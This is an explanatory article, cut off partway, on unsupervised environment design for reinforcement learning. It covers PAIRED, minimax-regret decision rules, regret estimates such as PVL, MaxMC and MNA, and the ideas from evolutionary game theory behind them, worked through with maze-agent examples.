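# Evolutionary game theory and unsupervised environment design for testing the robustness of reinforcement learning agents

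## Background: agents, levels and games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Agents often perform well in the environments they trained in and badly in others. Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods that address this weakness by automatically choosing training environments in response to how the agent is doing. Most of these methods treat the choice as a game between the agent and whatever proposes the environments. Evolutionary game theory, which began in biology, studies how the shares of competing strategies in a population rise and fall. It provides tools for updating, mixing and ranking trained agents.

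### A maze-solving agent

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the agent is a grey circle in an 8×8 maze that also contains a goal object, such as a red cross. At each step the agent receives an observation, a 128×128-pixel colour image, and chooses one of four actions: up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The episode also ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

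The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In practice it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available move. The return is the total reward over one episode. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth move has a return of 1 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.1, while one that runs out of time has a return of −20. Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. The usual training algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than average and limits how much any one update can change it.

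A high return on training mazes is a poor predictor of the return on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated square mazes of 3 to 25 cells a side. Each agent saw only the 9×9 patch of cells around it, so its network included a memory to compensate. They varied the number of distinct mazes in the training set, trained every agent for 256 million steps, and then scored each one on new mazes from the same generator.

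| Distinct training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

As the number of mazes increases from 8,000, the training score hardly changes, but the score on new mazes rises by almost 16 points. The training scores in the middle column therefore barely differ between an agent that fails one new maze in six and one that almost never fails.

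A policy can also perform well in training by relying on a cue that may not hold elsewhere. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment on 3×3 mazes in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. During training the colour of the key and door depended on the door's position, and in the test both were always grey. Every agent had almost zero regret in training, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. Only the agent whose representation of the image left out the colours could handle the grey doors. Another had learned to infer the route from the colour, which could not be detected from its training results.

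More training on the same environments does not always help either. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels from each of several games in ProcGen, a benchmark of video games whose levels are generated from a random seed. In heist, a maze game with keys and locks, agents trained for 8 million steps had an average return of 4.42 on the training levels and 2.88 on 100 held-out levels. After 25 million steps, the averages were 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the held-out levels, the latter no better than the 3.15 earned by random actions. The longer runs also used more parallel environments, so training length was not the only difference, and Keshari tested a single algorithm on a modest computing budget. Still, the heist curve published by the benchmark's creators also ends close to chance, near 2.

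### Levels and the space they come from

Researchers call one fully specified environment a level, a term borrowed from video games. For example, a level could be a maze with a particular arrangement of walls and a particular goal. The design space is the set of all levels that the environment's free parameters can produce. Design spaces grow quickly. If each cell of an 8×8 grid can be wall or floor, there are 2^64 layouts (about 1.8 × 10^19), even before placing the agent and the goal, and many of them leave no route between the two.

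Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this arrangement its formal description, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP:

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

Here A is the set of actions, O the set of observations and S the set of states, where a state is a complete description of the maze at one moment. T gives the probability of each next state, I determines what the agent observes in a given state, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Without Θ, this would be the standard description of a single partially observable environment. Θ holds the free parameters, and fixing them at a value θ gives one level, M_θ. The agent does not observe θ directly.

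Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change at every time step, which suits simulations where forces push on a robot's joints as it moves. One setting per episode is enough for mazes, and Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) use that simpler version in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*.

Training also requires a way to choose the levels the agent practises on. Domain randomisation draws θ from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one, regardless of the agent's ability. Dennis and colleagues define unsupervised environment design more broadly, as a function that takes the current policy and returns a distribution over levels. This definition includes domain randomisation, which returns the same distribution for every policy, but researchers usually reserve the term "unsupervised environment design" for methods that respond to the agent.

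To compare such methods, Dennis and colleagues ran zero-shot tests, in which they put each trained agent on levels it had never seen and allowed it no further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this restriction to distinguish the subject from transfer learning and meta-learning, which first let the agent practise for several episodes in the new setting. Agents trained by domain randomisation did well on test levels that differed from the training ones only in their number of blocks. On two hand-designed mazes they solved no trials, while agents trained with PAIRED, the method Dennis and colleagues introduced, solved 40% and 18%. Those figures are rough, since they come from five training runs with ten trials each, but the contrast is easy to explain. Randomly scattered blocks seldom line up into corridors, so agents trained on them have little chance to learn how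 to search one.

Random sampling does even worse when most designs are unsolvable. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues paired random levels with random instructions, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and many of the instructions required objects that the level did not contain. Agents trained on these pairs ended up solving almost no problems.

### Choosing levels as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of strategies. With two players, the payoffs fit into a table called the payoff matrix. Suppose one player picks a policy and the other, the generator, picks a level. The first player can choose a wall-follower, which keeps a wall on one side as it moves, or a goal-seeker, which heads straight for the goal and gets stuck in dead ends. The success rates below are invented.

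| | Winding corridors | Open room, goal in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-follower | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Goal-seeker | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the generator's payoff is the agent's with the sign reversed. The two payoffs then add up to zero in every cell, which makes this a zero-sum game. In every cell, one of the players can do better by switching. If the agent follows walls, the generator does better with the open room. The agent's best reply to the open room is goal-seeking, so the generator switches to corridors, and the agent goes back to following walls.

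The chase can stop if the players are allowed to randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each option. If the agent's side picks each of the two policies half the time, the success rate is 0.6 on either level, so the generator cannot lower it. If the generator offers corridors 40% of the time, each policy succeeds at a rate of 0.6, so the agent cannot raise it. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. The agent's mixture is also more robust than either policy by itself, because it guarantees a success rate of 0.6, while the wall-follower guarantees only 0.4 and the goal-seeker 0.3.

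John Nash defined this equilibrium in 1950 and proved that every finite game has one (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*). John von Neumann's minimax theorem, published in 1928, is an older and stronger result for two-player zero-sum games. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* recounts its place in the history of the field. In these games the equilibria are interchangeable, which means that an equilibrium strategy earns the same payoff whichever equilibrium the opponent's strategy comes from (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*). Neither theorem guarantees that two learners adjusting to each other will reach an equilibrium.

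The matrix above has four cells, but a real one would need a column for every level in the design space and a row for every setting of the network's weights. That is too large to write out, so training only samples it. The choice of payoff also matters, because a generator rewarded for every failure of the agent can simply build mazes with no way through. Much of the later work therefore uses regret as the generator's payoff.

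### Two origins, and two meanings of "evolutionary"

Classical game theory assumes that players reason about what their opponents will do. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption. In its biological setting, an animal inherits its strategy, and the payoff is reproductive success. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) examines why animals of the same species usually fight in a "limited war" fashion that causes no serious injury. Biologists had often explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. The paper uses game theory and computer simulation to show that restraint also benefits the individual animal.

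According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, R. C. Lewontin explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961, and Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common, in a 1972 essay. Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper made the idea widely known. Maynard Smith credited the idea to Price, whom he described as "better at having ideas than at publishing them" in a remark quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*. Price's manuscript had gone unpublished.

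Dennis and colleagues introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" in a 2020 paper. The theorem behind their method belongs to classical game theory. It concerns a Nash equilibrium, relies on the minimax theorem, and does not involve a population with changing shares.

The word "evolutionary" can be confusing here because computer scientists also use it for a kind of search. An evolutionary search produces new candidates by making altered copies of existing ones, scoring the copies and keeping the best. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) surveys the uses of this search in games, where the candidates may be the weights of a game-playing network, a plan of action or a level. One of its examples is ACCEL, an environment design method that changes a few tiles of a maze and keeps the new maze if the agent's regret on it is high.

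Evolutionary game theory in its basic form takes a list of strategies as given, without generating new ones, and models how their shares change when the payoff to each depends on what the others are doing. The small matrix used earlier can also describe a large population of wall-followers and goal-seekers facing a stock of levels. When 80% of the levels are corridors, wall-followers succeed 80% of the time and goal-seekers 40%, so wall-followers spread. When only 20% are corridors, the rates are 50% and 70%, so goal-seekers spread instead. The replicator dynamics express this as an equation in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff exceeds the population average.

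Evolutionary algorithms generate candidates, while evolutionary game theory models the shares of strategies in a population. Evolving mazes therefore does not by itself count as using evolutionary game theory. Shifting payoffs alone do not distinguish the two, because ACCEL's scores also change as the agent improves.

### Training for robustness and testing for it

Jiang defines robustness as the degree to which a policy trained on one distribution of levels, P_train(Θ), maintains its performance on another, P_test(Θ). A developer can choose the training distribution to improve the agent and the test distribution to check whether that worked. Performance on a level used for training is not evidence of how the agent will perform on unseen levels. Jiang also assumes that the test distribution is unknown during training, as is usual when an agent will be deployed outside the simulator.

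The source of the test levels affects what can be concluded from a good score. Cobbe and colleagues drew theirs from the generator that had made the training mazes, so their results measure performance on new mazes of a familiar kind. Dennis and colleagues designed their hardest mazes by hand and used separate validation environments to choose each method's settings for this comparison. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wrote 150 test problems by hand and also measured the solve rate on the worst-performing fraction of a large random sample. Two families of curriculum methods in their study performed about equally on the whole sample, but one was consistently ahead on the hardest part. Performance on the hardest part matters more for a claim about robustness, and an average over the whole sample hides it.

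Even with the levels fixed, the score depends on how the tester selects actions from the policy. The tester can sample from the network's probabilities or always take the most probable action. The two rules select nearly the same actions when a policy strongly favours one action in each state, but they diverged in Keshari's experiments, where the policies spread probability more evenly. In the game miner, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari also read the released code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven of them tested on held-out levels, and in nine of those the code did not explicitly set either rule at the point of evaluation.

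## What an environment generator should seek

The right target for a level generator depends on what counts as a good policy when nobody knows which levels the agent will meet after training. Decision theorists call such problems decisions under ignorance. The chooser knows the value of each option in every possible circumstance but has no probabilities for the circumstances. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares the main rules for these decisions by the axioms they satisfy. Dennis and colleagues matched three of these rules to three ways of generating levels.

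### Average, worst case and regret

Let U(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ.

The principle of insufficient reason, usually credited to Laplace, selects the option with the highest average payoff. The course notes *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* point out that this in effect assumes all circumstances are equally likely. Domain randomisation applies the rule to training, because an agent that practises on uniformly sampled levels learns to raise its average return over them.

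Abraham Wald's maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case, which here is the policy π that maximises min_θ U(π, θ). The matching generator looks for the level on which the current policy earns least. Dennis and colleagues call this generator a minimax adversary, and "minimax training" means training against it.

Minimax regret compares each result with what was possible in the same circumstances. Sinn (1980) credits the rule to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951. For a policy π and a level θ, the regret is

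Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

where π*_θ is the best policy for that particular level. The rule selects the policy that minimises max_θ Regret(π, θ), and the matching generator looks for the level with the largest regret. A hopeless level has no regret, because the best policy does no better there than any other.

Other decision rules also have matching generators. Dennis and colleagues proved that for almost any sensible ranking of policies, there is a generator that gives each policy levels on which the policies' average returns reproduce that ranking. The ranking must place one policy above another if its worst return exceeds the other's best, and must rank two policies equally if they earn the same fixed return on every level. The proof starts with the lowest-ranked policy and works up, giving each policy a mixture of levels on which its average return fits its place in the ranking.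 Such a mixture exists because blending a policy's best and worst levels can produce any average in between. The result covers deterministic policies in finite environments, where choosing a generator is therefore equivalent to choosing a decision rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a design space contains open rooms, mazes, and sealed rooms in which the agent cannot reach the goal. Policy A does well in open rooms and poorly in mazes, while policy B does moderately well in both. The returns below are invented.

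| | Open room | Maze | Sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Best achievable | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

If 80% of random layouts are open rooms, 10% are mazes and 10% are sealed, policy A has an average return of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 and policy B has 0.46. Domain randomisation therefore leads to A, which almost always fails in mazes. This result depends on the designer counting each layout as one possibility. If the three kinds of level have equal weight instead, B has the higher average return, 0.37 to 0.33. Jiang objects to randomisation because it requires arbitrary assumptions like this about the distribution.

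Maximin ranks the two policies equally because both have a worst return of 0, in the sealed room. A minimax adversary would keep generating sealed rooms, and the agent would learn nothing from them because it earns 0 whatever it does.

Subtracting each return from the best achievable one gives the regrets.

| | Open room | Maze | Sealed room | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
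| Policy B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A with probability 4/9, otherwise B | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 |

Minimax regret selects B over A, but a mixture of the two has a lower maximum regret. If the agent plays A with probability p, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − p) in the open room and 0.5p in the maze. Raising p reduces the regret in the open room and increases it in the maze, so the maximum is lowest when the two are equal. At p = 4/9, both are 2/9, or about 0.22. The generator's best mixture is open rooms with probability 5/9, mazes with probability 4/9 and no sealed rooms, which gives A and B the same expected regret of 2/9.

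The mixture has lower regret, but on the original 80/10/10 distribution it averages 0.58, well below policy A's 0.73. A designer who knows that the agent will mostly meet open rooms should use that knowledge, and Dennis and colleagues accept that environment design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the conditions of use.

### When low regret means success

Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, every return must fall in either a success band or a lower failure band, with a gap between them that is wider than either band. Second, some policy must succeed on every solvable level. That policy's return is always in the same band as the best policy's return for the level, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a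 regret at least as large as the gap there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

The other two criteria, maximin and average score, lack this property. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which one policy scores 100 on one level and −1 on another, while a second policy scores 0 on both. Maximin selects the second policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. In another example, with five levels, one policy scores 75 on every level, which counts as success. Five specialists each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. The average criterion selects a specialist, since each averages 80, even though a specialist's largest regret is 100 and the reliable policy's is 25.

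Randomising weakens the property. In the same five-level example, an agent that picks one of the specialists at random has an expected return of 80 on every level, and so an expected regret of 20. This is lower than the reliable policy's 25, but the agent fails outright in one episode out of five. Minimising expected regret ensures success only when a policy's outcome on each level is certain, or when some policy has zero regret on every level.

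The condition on the bands is also hard to meet. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, reaching the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and failure earns 0. Returns for success therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, a band 0.9 wide, while the gap between failure and the slowest success is only 0.1. As a result, the agent can have more regret on a maze it solves than on one it fails. If the quickest route through a long maze uses 80% of the time limit, the best return is 0.28, so an agent that fails has a regret of 0.28. If the best policy solves an easy maze in 4% of the time limit and the agent takes 50%, the agent's regret is 0.964 − 0.55, or about 0.41. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps the condition on rewards when it restates the guarantee that the agent will solve all solvable levels.

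### Regret depends on the alternatives

A policy's regret depends on what other policies could have done. Suppose a reckless policy C joins the example, with returns of 1.2 in the open room and 0 in the maze and the sealed room. The best achievable return in the open room rises to 1.2, which raises B's largest regret from 0.4 to 0.7. A's largest regret is still 0.5, and C's is 0.6. Minimax regret now ranks A above B, although neither policy has changed and C itself ranks below A.

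Decision theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats it as well known. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) gives an example in which the choice is between continuing with a delivery and checking the items first. Adding an option that doubles the gains and losses of continuing moves continuing ahead of checking, with a maximum expected regret of 10,000 against 14,999. Adding an option does not change how the existing options rank by expected utility or by worst-case expected utility. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any decision that has the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds an option with suitable costs.

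A reinforcement learning agent's regret is measured against the best return achievable by some class of policies. If the designer includes policies with larger networks or better sensors in that class, a different policy may have the smallest maximum regret. A claim of low regret is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class.

### How PAIRED works

Nobody can look up the best achievable return on a newly generated maze. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, estimates it by training a second agent. The protagonist is the student, the agent whose robustness matters. The antagonist plays the same levels and provides the standard of comparison. The generator is a third neural network, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary. Training repeats four steps:

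1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is its estimate of regret.
4. The generator and the antagonist update their networks to increase the estimate, and the protagonist updates its own to reduce it.

In the maze experiments, the generator placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time, on a 13×13 grid inside a border of walls. A random input let it vary the maze between episodes. The protagonist and antagonist saw only a 5×5 patch of the grid, and their networks had memory.

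A sealed maze gives both agents a return of 0, so the generator gets no reward for building one. It has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain in *PAIRED* why this should produce a curriculum, a sequence of levels that grows harder as the student improves. If the antagonist plays perfectly and the protagonist always scores 0, the gap equals the antagonist's return, which is higher on easier levels because faster solutions get more reward. With the maze reward above, a goal that takes 4% of the time limit gives a gap of 0.964, and one that takes 40% gives 0.64. The generator therefore gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the gap closes and the generator has to find a harder one.

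The argument assumes a strong antagonist, but in practice the antagonist starts as untrained as the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues also found the regret signal noisy. For their study of maze complexity, they got the best results by training both agents on the ordinary maze reward and using regret only for the generator. In the runs they used for the transfer tests, they trained the agents on regret as well.

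### The first experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and minimax training. For minimax training, they removed the antagonist and rewarded the generator with the negative of the student's return. They also ran a variant of minimax training with populations of agents and generators. They tuned the methods equally and ran each five times.

"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" reports the shortest path from start to goal in each maze that agents solved during training. Under PAIRED, the mazes began with short paths and few blocks and became more complex, and the agents went on to solve mazes with longer paths. Agents trained with either form of minimax solved mazes with path lengths similar to those solved under domain randomisation.

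The zero-shot tests also covered minimax training, which did well on mazes with 50 blocks but clearly worse than the other two methods. In a grid of sixteen rooms, PAIRED did much better than the other two. The success rates of all three methods on the two hardest mazes were as follows.

| | PAIRED | Minimax training | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

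The experiment had so few training runs that its ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact rates. Even the best method failed most of its attempts on both mazes.

In a further experiment, the generator applied extra turning forces at each time step to the joints of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The generator's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training, with no limit on how it used that strength afterwards. Under minimax training, the generator at full strength drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED generator had to leave the task feasible for the antagonist. When Dennis and colleagues then changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED agents earned more reward than the minimax agents.

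Jaques and Dennis also report a follow-up in which the generator built web pages, starting with a few elements and progressing to many. Agents trained with an improved version of PAIRED reached a 75% success rate on standard web-navigation tasks, four times that of the strongest competing curriculum.

### The guarantee at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy if the three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and generator are playing a joint best response to the protagonist. In a joint best response, the pair could not widen the gap even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy at the same time.

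The proof treats the antagonist and generator as one player. That player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem applies. The reasoning fits on one line. Let π* be the protagonist's equilibrium policy, σ* the combined player's equilibrium strategy and G(π, σ) the expected gap. For every other policy π,

max_σ G(π, σ) ≥ G(π, σ*) ≥ G(π*, σ*) = max_σ G(π*, σ)

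The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as any single value. The second holds because the protagonist has no better reply to σ* than π*, and the equality holds because the combined player has no better reply to π* than σ*. Therefore, no policy has a smaller maximum regret than π*.

The worked example shows what can go wrong without the joint condition. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both play policy A and the generator offers only open rooms. Neither agent can gain by switching to B alone, because B does worse in open rooms, and the generator cannot gain by offering mazes, because both agents would fail them equally. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium with a measured regret of 0, even though the protagonist's true regret on mazes is 0.5. To expose that regret, the generator would have to switch to mazes and the antagonist to B at the same time.

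Without assuming that the antagonist and the generator coordinate, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak. They also tested two variants that break this coordination, one that uses populations and one that makes the currently better agent the antagonist. Both transferred better than domain randomisation and minimax training but worse than the original PAIRED.

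A stronger conclusion follows if one policy can be optimal on every level at once. *SPADE* (2026) proves such a result for a reasoning agent that trains against an environment designer. Its assumptions guarantee that a universally optimal policy exists, and under them every pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises) leaves the agent with zero regret on every environment. If any regret remained, the designer could gain by moving to the environment where it occurs. The three-level example has no universally optimal policy among its options, so some regret remains even at equilibrium.

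### From equilibrium to robustness

The theorem concerns the largest regret over a given set of levels. To conclude that a trained agent will be robust in use, we also have to assume that the algorithm measures regret correctly, that the generator finds the levels that matter, that the largest regret is the right target, that the game reaches equilibrium, and that the design space contains the conditions the agent will face.

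PAIRED measures regret against the antagonist, so the estimate is too low wherever the antagonist is weak. The estimate can also be too high, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best episode with the protagonist's average. Suppose two identical agents each solve a maze half the time, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each has three attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 7/8, so the expected gap is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375, although neither agent is better. Jiang found a related fault in a car-racing environment, where PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. Later methods use other substitutes for true regret.

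The generator also has to learn to find high-regret levels, and the way it builds levels affects which ones it can discover. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that moved through the grid cell by cell, choosing whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing. Agents trained with it solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspected that the untrained generator produced mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent could learn from those, so the generator received no signal for improvement. The theorem excludes this failure by assuming that the generator's response is the best one available.

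Whether the largest regret is the right target depends on the designer's purpose. The criterion gives a rare level as much influence as a common one, which makes sense if the frequencies are unknown or if a failure on the rare level would be very serious. It also treats equal shortfalls in return as equally bad, so losing 0.3 by taking a slow route counts the same as losing 0.3 by failing to arrive. If one matters more, the designer has to express that through the reward.

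The fourth premise is that training ends at or near an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not converge, and in the three-level example, players who always switch to their best reply cycle. An approximate equilibrium would still be useful. If the protagonist could reduce its expected regret by at most ε by changing its policy, and the generator's side could raise it by at most δ, then the protagonist's worst-case regret is within ε + δ of the minimum possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) derives bounds of this form and also considers games that have no equilibrium. For those it measures the minimax gap, the difference between the lowest worst-case regret the agent can achieve and the highest regret the generator can force. In the example, an agent that must commit to a single policy has a worst-case regret of at least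 0.4, which it achieves with B, while a generator that mixes levels can force only 2/9. The gap is about 0.18, and it disappears if the agent can randomise too.

Finally, the guarantee covers only levels in the design space. An agent can have the lowest possible regret on every arrangement of blocks and still be unable to get through a door if no level contained one. The hand-designed test mazes also consist of walls and a goal on a grid, so success on them is evidence only that the agent can handle new arrangements of familiar parts. A design space can also leave out other agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a curriculum method that selects the level and opponent together for two-player games. Samvelyan estimated the student's regret for combinations of 16 random levels and a population of opponents in laser-tag and car-racing games. Separately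 choosing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret did not give the pair with the highest regret. A design space that varied the levels but kept one opponent would have omitted such combinations.

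## Measuring regret when the best policy is unknown

Regret compares the return an agent obtains on a level with the best achievable return. The agent's return is easy to estimate by letting it play, but the best achievable return is much harder to find. In a plain maze, a program that sees the whole map can find the shortest route and calculate the best return from it. For a robot steering between obstacles, there is usually no such method, so somebody would have to train a separate agent on that one level until it stopped improving, and repeat this for each of the thousands of levels that a training run considers. Environment design methods therefore score levels with substitutes for regret, calculated from episodes that agents have already played.

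### Four substitutes and their errors

PAIRED's substitute is the gap between its two agents. If the antagonist's returns on a level are A₁ to Aₙ and the protagonist's are P₁ to Pₙ, then

gap = max(A₁, …, Aₙ) − (P₁ + … + Pₙ)/n

A weak antagonist makes the gap too low, and this error is hard to avoid because both agents learn from the same levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tests PAIRED in mazes where a locked door can block the route, so the agent must first fetch a key. If the antagonist has never needed a key, it fails such a maze, as does the protagonist. The gap is then close to zero, so the generator gets almost no reward for building more mazes of that kind. Agents trained with PAIRED did about as well as those trained with domain randomisation in plain mazes, but extremely badly in mazes that required the key.

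The other three substitutes don't need a second agent. They use the value function V, which predicts future return and which PPO trains alongside the policy.

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far the agent's results exceed this prediction:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ), where δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Here T is the length of the episode, rₜ the reward and oₜ the observation at step t, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much later steps count. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent went on to collect minus the return V predicted. PPO already calculates these sums for its own updates, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But only positive sums count, so a level on which the agent does worse than predicted scores 0, even though this is likely to happen on a difficult level.

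Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the unknown best return with the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

MaxMC estimates regret by subtracting the return the agent predicts from R_max, the highest return it has earned on the level so far. R_max is a good stand-in for the best possible return only after the agent has found a good solution. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 0.9, and the agent earns 0.3 every time and predicts 0.3. MaxMC is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, while the true regret is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. MaxMC also relies on the reward arriving at the end of the episode, since it compares the return of a whole episode with predictions made partway through.

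Maximised negative advantage (MNA), which the same 2026 paper introduced, is high when the agent reaches a good position and then wastes it. Suppose the agent comes within sight of the goal, where V rises to 0.8, then turns away and runs out of time. In a deterministic environment, the best policy could repeat the same moves up to that point, so if the prediction is right, the best return is at least 0.8. The agent's return was 0, so its regret is at least 0.8. PVL for the same episode would be 0 (with γ = λ = 1), because the agent never did better than predicted.

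To turn this into a formula, let Rₜ^(m) be the reward collected over the next m steps plus the prediction at the end of them, all discounted:

Rₜ^(m) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(m−1) rₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + γ^m V(sₜ₊ₘ)

Gₜ^(n) = max(Rₜ^(0), …, Rₜ^(n)) − Rₜ^(n)

The final score averages Gₜ^(n) over look-ahead distances n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step, and then averages the result over all time steps in the episode. Short look-aheads depend more on the value function, while long ones are more affected by chance events in a single episode, so averaging them is a compromise.

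The weakness of MNA is that it depends on V, which can be wrong. If V overestimates the return on a sealed maze, MNA is high even though no agent can obtain that return. The paper therefore sets the score to 0 on any level the agent has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent.

In the example with returns of 0.9 and 0.3, PVL and MNA would also be 0 if the prediction stayed at 0.3 throughout, because none of the three scores is affected by a return that the agent has neither earned nor predicted.

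### Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed giving up the attempt to estimate regret and looking for levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. If the agent's success rate on a level is p, its learnability is

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, is 0 when the agent always fails, 0.25 when it succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. The factor p is the chance that an episode ends in a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a pass/fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. The formula comes from ProCuRL, a curriculum method published in 2023. The ProCuRL paper shows that in two simple learning problems, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) is the same as choosing the one with the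 largest expected improvement.

This example compares the scores on solvable levels where success returns 1 and failure returns 0. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so most levels look alike to it, and V predicts 0.8 throughout each of these levels. The calculation uses γ = λ = 1 and averages over many episodes.

| Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | MNA | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
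| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, PVL is twice as high on a level the agent has mastered as on one it fails half the time, and MaxMC is the same on both. Both errors come from the predictions, V. If V matched the agent's true success rate on every level, PVL would equal p(1 − p), and MaxMC would equal the true regret wherever the agent had succeeded at least once. MNA does well here, but it depends on the same predictions and would shrink if V were too low, whereas learnability does not use V.

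### What the usual scores turned out to track

Before "No Regrets", researchers generally assumed that PVL and MaxMC approximated regret reasonably well. Rutherford and colleagues checked this in JaxNav, their environment in which a simulated robot uses laser range readings to drive through a cluttered map. They used the best agent trained with prioritised level replay (PLR), a method that stores high-scoring levels in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and ran the agent on them again to calculate the scores.

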